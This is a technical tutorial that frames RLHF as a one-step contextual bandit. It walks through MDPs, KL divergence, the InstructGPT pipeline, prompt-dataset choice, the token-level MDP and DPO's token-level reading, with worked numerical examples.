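# RLHF as a One-Step Reinforcement Learning Problem: Prompts as States, Completions as Actions, and a Learned Reward

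## Reinforcement learning and language models: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict their preferences by scoring answers, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and from 2019 on language models that continued or summarised text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 across a broad range of written instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

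RLHF suits tasks that are easier to judge than to specify. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that a reader can easily spot a helpful answer but would struggle to define "helpful" as a formula. Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, and human comparisons are one way to get it.

Most of RLHF's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a field that developed around control problems such as steering a robot or playing a game.

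### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the decisions act on. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each time step *t*, the thermostat reads the room's temperature, which is the state $s_t$, and switches the heater on or off, which is the action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a single number that is high when the room is near 70°F. The room then warms or cools to a new temperature $s_{t+1}$, a change called the state transition. The transition is usually uncertain, since someone may have left a window open, for example, so it is given by a probability, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

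The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. A good thermostat's policy turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and off with probability 1 otherwise. An untrained thermostat switches the heater on and off more or less at random, so the temperature swings. The agent learns by trying actions, collecting rewards and shifting probability towards the actions that brought more reward.

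A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of such a problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a reward function, a distribution $\rho_0$ from which the first state is drawn, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the present state and action must contain all the information from the past that affects what happens next. If the radiators stayed hot for twenty minutes after the heater went off, room temperature alone would not be enough, and the state would also have to include the temperature of the radiators.

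An episode is one run of the problem from a first state to an end, and the horizon *T* is the number of steps in it. The record of an episode, state by state and action by action, is a trajectory, for which the usual symbol is $\tau$. Its probability is a product of everything that had to happen along the way:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \cdots \times \pi(a_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1})\,P(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

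For example, suppose the room starts at 68°F in half of all episodes. A half-trained thermostat turns the heater on with probability 0.8 whenever the room is below 70°F, and a running heater warms the room by one degree with probability 0.9. In one two-step trajectory, the room starts at 68°F, the heater goes on, the room reaches 69°F, the heater goes on again, and the room reaches 70°F. The formula gives this trajectory a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.26. Training can change only the two factors of 0.8, which come from the policy. The other factors come from the environment, and in most problems the agent has no direct access to them.

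### Return, discount and horizon

The agent's aim is a high total over the whole episode, even where that means accepting a low reward now. The total is the return. In its usual form it multiplies each reward by a power of the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return, with the expectation taken over the trajectories the policy might produce. If the thermostat receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the room within a degree of its target and 0 otherwise, the rewards in the trajectory above are 0 and then 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, its return is 0.9.

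*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two purposes for discounting. It keeps the return finite when the task has no end. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 100 with $\gamma$ = 0.99. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, an agent with $\gamma$ = 0.99 receives a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. The reward is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. With $\gamma$ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward. When the horizon is fixed and known in advance, the return is finite without discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

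A second textbook problem, CartPole, shows why control problems need all these concepts. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns 1 for every step until the pole leans by 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre, so the length of the episode depends on how well the agent balances the pole. A push that straightens the pole now may also send the cart towards the end of its track, ending the episode thirty steps later. That push still earns the usual reward of 1. To learn from the failure, the agent has to work out which of many earlier pushes caused it.

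### Contextual bandits

Some decision problems, called contextual bandits, have no such delayed consequences. The learner sees a context, chooses one action, and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. In one of Murphy's examples, a website chooses an advertisement to show beside a page, and the visitor either clicks on it or doesn't. The choice doesn't affect which page the next visitor arrives on. In Murphy's other example, a clinical trial, the context is the patient's characteristics and the action is the treatment.

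The difference from an MDP lies in the transitions. In an MDP the next state depends on the present state and the action. In a contextual bandit each new context comes from the same distribution whatever the learner did before. The product of many factors above therefore shrinks to two, the probability of the context and the probability of the action:

$$p_\pi(s, a) = \rho_0(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The horizon is 1, so the discount factor has no effect. An agent that considers only the immediate reward is at no disadvantage here, but it might do badly at CartPole.

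The learner still has to learn by trial and error, because it finds out what the advertisement it chose was worth but learns nothing directly about the others. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, every example comes with the right answer. The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must try them to find the best one. That original problem has no context, since the row of machines is always the same.

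### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats this until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Generating text this way, with each token conditional on the ones before it, is called autoregressive generation.

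The text that the user supplies is the prompt, $x$, and the whole text that the model produces in reply is the completion, $y$. If the completion consists of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_L$, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens already written:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model might assign probability 0.9 to "Paris", then 0.8 to a full stop, then 0.95 to the end-of-text token. The completion "Paris." then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The symbol π denotes both a language model and a policy because a language model is a policy in the sense above. It assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation.

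For longer texts the product becomes tiny. A completion of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

There are also too many possible completions to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives around 10^470 different sequences of 100 tokens. A model can still sample from this set and compute the probability of any one member.

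### The three stages of RLHF

Before using any human feedback, developers train a model to predict the next token in text, using about 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more for current models. The result, called a base model, continues text in a likely way, which is often not what a user wants. Lambert's lecture gives an example with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model of Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

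Classical RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues carried it out for InstructGPT, starts from a base model and has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability of the tokens in those answers. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model, $r_\phi(x, y)$, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used no new human labels. A frozen copy of the model from the first stage served as the reference policy,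 $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the training penalised the new policy for drifting away from it.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted.

Developers have since added to the recipe. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, often with a large share of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. These rewards come from a check, such as an answer key or a test suite, instead of a reward model. Some developers also train several specialist models and combine their skills in one model.

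### KL divergence

Penalising drift requires a measure of it. RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the trained policy and the reference policy. For a given prompt it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is the average, over completions drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of a ratio: the completion's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

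Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, "yes" and "no". The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

If training had changed nothing, both logarithms would be zero and so would the divergence, which is never negative. The divergence grows quickly when training makes a completion likely that was rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy had given "yes" a probability of only 0.01 and the trained policy gave it 0.99, the divergence would be about 4.5 nats. The divergence is infinite if the trained policy gives a positive probability to a completion that has zero probability under the reference policy.

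KL divergence is not a true metric, as Lambert notes, although people often call it the "KL distance" between two models. It fails to be one partly because the order of the two policies matters. In the yes-or-no example, swapping them and averaging over the reference policy's answers gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. RLHF normally averages over the trained policy's completions, which training generates anyway.

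Training programs can't compute this average exactly for real completions, because it runs over all possible texts, so they estimate it from samples. For each sampled completion, they sum the differences between the two models' log-probabilities over its tokens. A single sample can give a negative total even though the true divergence cannot be negative. In the example above, a draw of "no" contributes ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, but the average over many draws settles near 0.368.

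## From many steps to one: prompts as states, completions as actions

RLHF uses the vocabulary of Markov decision processes but only some of their parts. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer is a single action. The reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. Because each episode has only one action, the problem is a contextual bandit, without the long sequence of pushes that made CartPole difficult.

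### What changes, part by part

In a control problem, the distribution of first states, $\rho_0$, describes how the world happens to be when an episode begins. In RLHF, developers choose this distribution by assembling a dataset of prompts, $\mathcal{D}$, which is sampled at random during training. The dataset doesn't need to contain answers. For example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The articles and posts came with human-written summaries, but the reinforcement learning used only the articles and posts.

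The action is now a whole completion rather than a single push. In the story task, the policy continued an excerpt with 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which gave it about 7 × 10^112 possible actions, compared with two in CartPole. A completion can count as one action because each token is simply added to the text, so the tokens determine every intermediate state, as Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REBEL*. They treat the entire sequence as a single "arm" of a bandit.

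The reward also applies to the completion as a whole. Lambert contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each next token of one particular answer. RLHF adjusts the model at the level of the response, using a signal about which responses are better and which to avoid.

As in any contextual bandit, the horizon *T* is 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ has no effect. Researchers still report setting $\gamma$ to 1, because their software usually processes a completion token by token. According to Lambert, this setting helps the algorithm treat every token as part of the same action.

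Finally, an agent in a control problem usually begins with random behaviour, like the untrained thermostat, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model that already produces readable text most of the time. Starting randomly would be hopeless with 10^112 actions, because almost every random string of tokens is gibberish. With a pretrained model, training only has to shift probability among texts that the model can already write. Ziegler and colleagues began with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

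### Deriving the objective

The derivation starts from the expected return, the quantity that an agent in an MDP tries to maximise. Written out term by term, it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}\, r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\right]$$

When *T* = 1, only the first term remains, and $\gamma$ doesn't appear in it. The trajectory consists of a first state, one action and a final state, and its probability is

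$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\,\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)$$

The reward doesn't depend on the final state $s_1$. Averaging over all possible final states therefore multiplies the reward by the sum of their probabilities, which is 1, and the transition term drops out. It remains to write $x$ for the state, $y$ for the action, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of first states and $r_\phi$ for the reward:

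$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x, y)$$

The one-step objective is the average score of the policy's completions over prompts from the dataset. Ziegler and colleagues wrote it in this form in 2019. In practice, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

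The formula contains no unknown environment, because developers have the prompts, policy and reward model on their own computers. But the inner sum has far too many terms to add up, so training estimates it from samples.

For an example small enough to work out by hand, suppose that the dataset contains a single prompt and that the model can give only three completions, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. The expected reward of the reference policy is

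$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$$

If training moves the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected reward rises to 1.3. The maximum is 2, which the policy reaches by always answering C.

To get there, the policy has to sample C and receive its score. At a probability of 0.2, it samples C about once in five attempts. Ziegler and colleagues' training runs were two million attempts long. If the reference policy had given C a probability of one in a billion, a run of that length would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of producing C even once. The starting policy therefore largely determines which high-scoring completions training can find.

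The table below adapts a comparison in Lambert's textbook, with CartPole as the example of standard reinforcement learning.

| | Standard reinforcement learning (CartPole) | One-step RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| First state | Position and motion of the cart and pole | A prompt from the dataset |
| Action | One push, left or right | A whole completion |
| Transition | The push moves the cart and pole to a new state | None: the completion doesn't affect the next prompt |
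| Reward | A fixed rule of the environment, applied at every step | One score from a learned reward model for the whole completion |
| Horizon | Many steps, for as long as the pole stays up | One step |
| Discount factor | Usually below 1 | No effect in the one-step objective; set to 1 in software |
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained language model |

### Why there are no transitions

After the policy has answered one prompt, training draws another from the dataset, whatever the model wrote. If the model ends an answer by asking the user a question, no reply follows. The next prompt may ask for ten science fiction books or a summary of a news article. In symbols, the probability of the next prompt $x'$ is

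$$P(x' \mid x, y) = \mathcal{D}(x')$$

One could still string *N* prompts together and call them one long episode. Every prompt in the episode would then have the same distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, and every step would have the same expected reward, $J(\pi)$. The expected return would be

$$J(\pi) + \gamma J(\pi) + \cdots + \gamma^{N-1} J(\pi) = \left(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{N-1}\right) J(\pi)$$

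The factor in brackets is a positive number that doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy with the best return over the long episode is also the one that does best on a single prompt. We can therefore end the episode after each answer without changing which policy is best. The same argument fails for CartPole, because each push changes the states that come next.

The formulation assumes that prompts are independent of what the model writes. This is true by construction within a training run on a fixed dataset, but less true from one model to the next. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from people using earlier InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface. Users seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask contractors to write the first ones. The behaviour of earlier models thus shaped the prompts used to train their successors,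 but the objective has no term for that effect.

A second assumption is that the prompt contains everything needed to judge the answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and noted that some posts are follow-ups, which a reader can't fully understand without the original post. A follow-up on its own is therefore an incomplete state.

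If these assumptions hold, the policy doesn't need to plan beyond its answer. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe modern reinforcement learning as strongly dependent on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In a one-step problem there is no next state, so the value of a completion is its expected reward. A proof or a short story still needs a plan, but the objective scores that plan as part of a single action.

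The policy also has no dynamics to explore. An agent learning CartPole has to find out what a push does to the pole, whereas in RLHF the policy only has to find out which completions score well. This search is easier in one respect than in most bandit problems, because a training program can give the model the same prompt many times. A doctor can't give the same patient two different treatments from the same starting point and compare the results. The algorithm that Gao and colleagues propose depends on this repetition, since it draws two completions for each prompt and learns from the difference between their rewards.

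The objective also gives the model no incentive to influence later prompts. Suppose a model answers only half of a question, so the user has to come back and ask for the rest. One-step training ends after the first answer, so the model gets no reward for bringing the user back. It also gains nothing by steering users towards questions that are easier to answer well. A trained model may still do these things. The people who compare answers might prefer ones that tempt the reader to continue, and the reward model would then reward those answers directly. The model may also have learned the habit from human writing during pretraining. Training on whole conversations can bring the incentive back.

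### From machine translation to InstructGPT

Machine translation researchers framed the problem this way before anyone applied this framing to large language models. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016, first presented at a conference in 2015), Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy had in mind a system that adapts to a user who rates its translations. "Structured prediction" means predicting an output with many connected parts, such as a sentence. "Bandit" means that the system gets feedback only on the one output it produced.

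Sokolov and colleagues simulated the user. Their system picked a translation from a list of candidates, and they scored it against a reference translation using BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping words and phrases. The learning algorithm received only a single number, 1 − BLEU, without access to the reference. Translation quality improved, and the results were comparable to those of methods that learn from more informative feedback.

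*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the same protocol to neural networks. The learner receives an input, produces one output and gets a score for it. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) describes a public competition on the problem held that year. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) already used the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" for a system that learns from users' quick ratings. Its ratings were also simulated, but they imitated the skew and inconsistency of human ratings, and the algorithm worked despite these flaws.

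In this protocol, every translation the system learns from needs its own rating. Ziegler and colleagues removed that requirement by first training a reward model. They needed about 5,000 human comparisons for the story tasks and 60,000 for their main summarisation models. The reward model could then score two million completions, far more than the labellers could have rated individually. The paper defines an episode as a pair $(x, y)$ and sets $\gamma$ to 1. In the summarisation tasks, the prompt was an article or post of up to 500 tokens followed by "TL;DR:", and the completion was a summary of up to 75 tokens.

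Stiennon and colleagues kept this structure and focused on Reddit. Their dataset had 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for validation. The reward model scored only complete summaries, and each episode ended when the policy produced the end token. Training ran for a million episodes, so each remaining post was used eight or nine times on average.

Ouyang and colleagues revived the term "bandit" for InstructGPT, describing the setting as "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt". The model responds, the environment returns a reward from the reward model, and the episode ends. The researchers used 31,144 customer prompts for training and kept another 16,185 for validation. Half of the training prompts were no longer than 62 tokens, though the longest had more than 2,000.

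Recent textbooks and surveys describe the setup similarly. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, lists three core changes from standard reinforcement learning: a reward model replaces the reward function, state transitions disappear, and the reward applies to the whole response without discounting. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, start from the full MDP and simplify it to a contextual bandit with independent prompts. In their statistical terms, the prompt is a covariate and the completion is an output drawn from a distribution that depends on it. Both texts qualify the one-step description. Lambert calls the horizon "often" a single step, and Liu, Shi and Sun attribute the simplification to "many" RLHF methods.

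### Choosing the prompts

The objective weights each prompt by $\mathcal{D}(x)$, the probability of drawing it. These weights can matter because a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that improves its answers to one prompt can make its answers to another worse. If a policy could adjust its answers to each prompt separately, it would give the best-scoring answer to every prompt in the dataset, however small its weight.

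Suppose we add a second prompt to the one with completions A, B and C, and a small change to the model raises the expected reward on the first prompt by 0.1 but lowers it on the second by 0.05. This change raises the objective by 0.025 if training draws the two prompts equally often, but lowers it by 0.02 if training draws the second prompt 80% of the time. Choosing which prompts to include, and how often, is therefore part of deciding what the model should be good at.

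For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from the Playground but none from customers' finished products, partly because it was easier to get users' consent in the Playground. They took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, so that heavy users wouldn't dominate, filtered out personal information, and removed prompts that shared a long opening with others. In the reward model's dataset, which had a similar mix to the one for reinforcement learning, 45.6% of the prompts asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, and 4.2% asked for a summary. The same gain in average reward would therefore raise the overall average about eleven times as much on generation prompts as on summarisation prompts. Over 96% of the prompts were in English.

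Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the training data mattered. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of public language tasks with instructions, and did the same with a similar collection called T0. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

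A fairer comparison is with the model from InstructGPT's first stage, which, like the FLAN and T0 models, had only supervised training. That model learned from only about 13,000 prompts, yet the FLAN model's answers beat its answers just 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's just 26.8%. The training sets differed in their example answers as well as their prompts, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap. Ouyang and colleagues give the mix of tasks as one reason. Public collections favour tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

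The choice of prompts also affects whether a policy can do well with a simple strategy such as copying. Stiennon and colleagues decided against training on a widely used set of news articles because their labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written reference summary. Simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts, so a policy had to do more to earn a high score. They used only posts from forums that a general reader could follow. To limit the influence of length, they also required that the posts' writers had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens.

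Training also changes how a model responds to prompts outside the dataset, sometimes for the better. Stiennon and colleagues trained their models only on Reddit posts, yet the models summarized news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news, when the summaries were of similar length. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although its training included few examples of either. But it did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To reduce these declines, Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which in effect added a second term to the objective for abilities that the prompts didn't cover.

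Some later developers used different prompts for different stages of training. Lambert writes that the last stage of Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts, chosen to improve core skills such as mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning problems first and added prompts for general preferences in a later stage.

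## Treating each token as a step instead

The one-step formulation treats a whole answer as a single action, although a language model writes the answer one token at a time. We can also describe a 200-token answer as an episode of 200 steps, each with its own state and action. With the standard RLHF reward, both descriptions give the same objective. But the token-level description can also include information about parts of an answer, and researchers disagree about how much this helps.

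### The token-level MDP

In the token-level MDP, the first state is the prompt, and each later state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_t)$. The action $a_t$ is the next token, $y_{t+1}$. The transition appends this token to the text with probability 1:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_t, a_t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

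The episode ends when the completion does. In Ziegler and colleagues' story task, the policy chooses among 50,257 tokens at each of 24 steps, instead of choosing once among about 7 × 10^112 completions.

This is an unusually simple MDP. Its transitions involve no chance, unlike the thermostat's. The text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state. The possible states form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a finished completion at the end of each branch.

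The reward model scores only finished completions. The last token therefore receives the whole score, $r_\phi(x, y)$, and every other token receives zero, apart from the per-token penalty for drifting from the reference policy. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) reports that widely used open-source versions of PPO assign rewards this way.

### Why the two descriptions agree

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of the prompt multiplied by one policy factor and one transition factor for each token. Every transition factor is 1, so only the policy's factors remain:

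$$p_\pi(\tau) = \mathcal{D}(x) \times \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times 1 \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times 1 \times \cdots = \mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

With $\gamma$ = 1, the return is a row of zeros followed by the score, which adds up to $r_\phi(x, y)$. The expected return is therefore

$$\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x, y) = J(\pi)$$

This is the one-step objective. The two descriptions give every policy the same objective value, not just the best one. They also allow the same policies, because any probability distribution over completions can be written as a product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it.

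Suppose a prompt asks for a two-word description of a soup. The model's first word is "very" with probability 0.6 or "too" with probability 0.4. After "very", it writes "good" or "hot" with probability 0.5 each. After "too", it writes "good" with probability 0.25 and "hot" with probability 0.75. Each word is one token, and the answer ends after the second.

| Completion | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
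| very good | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 4 |
| very hot | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 2 |
| too good | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 0 |
| too hot | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 | 1 |

The one-step calculation averages the four scores:

$$0.3 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 2.1$$

The token-level calculation works backwards. After "very", the expected score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. After "too", it is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Before the first word, it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 2.1, as before. If training raises the probability of "very" to 0.8, both calculations give 2.55.

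The two objectives are equal for every setting of the model's parameters, so they have the same gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the objective fastest. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) starts from the token-level gradient and reduces it to the one-step gradient.

### What the token-level view adds

The backward calculation produced the expected scores after "very" and "too", which the one-step description doesn't contain. In reinforcement learning, each of these expected scores is the value of a state, $V(s_t)$. PPO trains a second network to estimate the value of unfinished text, because the tree is far too large to calculate these values exactly.

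Values let us divide the credit for a score among the tokens. Writing "very" raises the expected score from 2.1 to 3, a gain of 0.9, and writing "good" next raises it from 3 to 4, a gain of 1. If the model had written "too" instead of "very", the expected score would have fallen by 1.35. The changes along any completion add up to its score minus 2.1. They show which choices helped, though they add no new judgement about the soup.

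The token-level MDP also allows a reward at every step. Researchers call such frequent rewards dense and rare ones sparse. If the token rewards for each completion add up to its original score, every policy's expected return stays the same. If the totals differ from the scores by the same amount for all completions of a prompt, the best policy is still the same. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding the change in some function of the state to each reward, a technique called potential-based reward shaping, also doesn't change which policy is best. Over an episode, the changes cancel except for the function's values at the first and last states.

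Discounting, by contrast, changes the objective. With a reward only at the end, a completion of *L* tokens has a return of $\gamma^{L-1} r_\phi(x, y)$. Suppose a 50-token answer scores 2 and a 200-token answer scores 3. With $\gamma$ = 1, the longer answer has the higher return. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the returns are about 1.22 and 0.41, so the shorter answer does. If the scores are −2 and −3 instead, the same discount favours the longer answer because its penalty arrives later. Discounting therefore adds a preference about length that people did not express when comparing answers.

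RLHF typically avoids discounting, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q*. There are exceptions, such as REINFORCE++, which has a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 in Cai's summary. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 200-token answer would receive only about 14% of the final reward.

### Reading a preference-trained model token by token

Rafailov and colleagues' main subject is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. Its original derivation treats the whole answer as one action. A policy trained this way implies a score for each answer, which splits into one term per token:

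$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the terms for individual tokens are meaningful, which isn't obvious because people compared only whole answers.

Their argument uses a Q-function, which gives the expected total of future rewards after a particular action in a particular state. $Q^*(s, a)$ is this total if the model chooses token $a$ and then continues as well as possible, taking the KL penalty into account. $V^*(s)$ is the corresponding value before the choice. The best policy satisfies

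$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

A language model already computes its probabilities in this form. It produces a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, exponentiates the logits, and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. We can therefore read the logits, multiplied by $\beta$, as values of $Q^*$.

In this view, any language model is optimal for some token-level reward function, though that function may be very odd. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q^*$. The proof works backwards from finished completions and relies on the fact that text never returns to an earlier state. Training on human preferences then searches for a model whose implied rewards match people's choices.

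For the best policy, each token's term is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

If the only reward comes at the end, the term for each token before the last is the change in value that the token causes. Over a whole completion, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus $V^*(x)$. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels as well. DPO therefore has the same training loss in the token-level MDP as in the one-step problem.

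We can check this with the soup example, using the original probabilities as the reference policy and $\beta$ = 1. The best policy writes "very" with probability 0.95 instead of 0.6, and then "good" with probability 0.88 instead of 0.5. The terms for these two tokens are 0.46 and 0.57, which add up to 1.03. For "very hot", the terms are 0.46 and −1.43, which add up to −0.97. The totals differ by 2, as do the scores of 4 and 2. The difference comes entirely from the second word, since both answers begin with "very".

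This calculation assumes a perfectly trained policy. A real one learns from a limited set of comparisons and may credit the wrong tokens. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In one example, the writer of a post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to mention an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The terms for the false details stood out, while those for the other tokens barely changed. Two other examples gave similar results. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study.

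They also tested a prediction about search. If the token terms combine reward and value, looking for a completion with high probability under the trained policy should resemble looking for one with high reward. They used beam search, which extends several promising partial texts at once. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, summaries found with five beams beat the human-preferred summaries 10–15% more often than those found with one beam. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, because the implied reward is imperfect.

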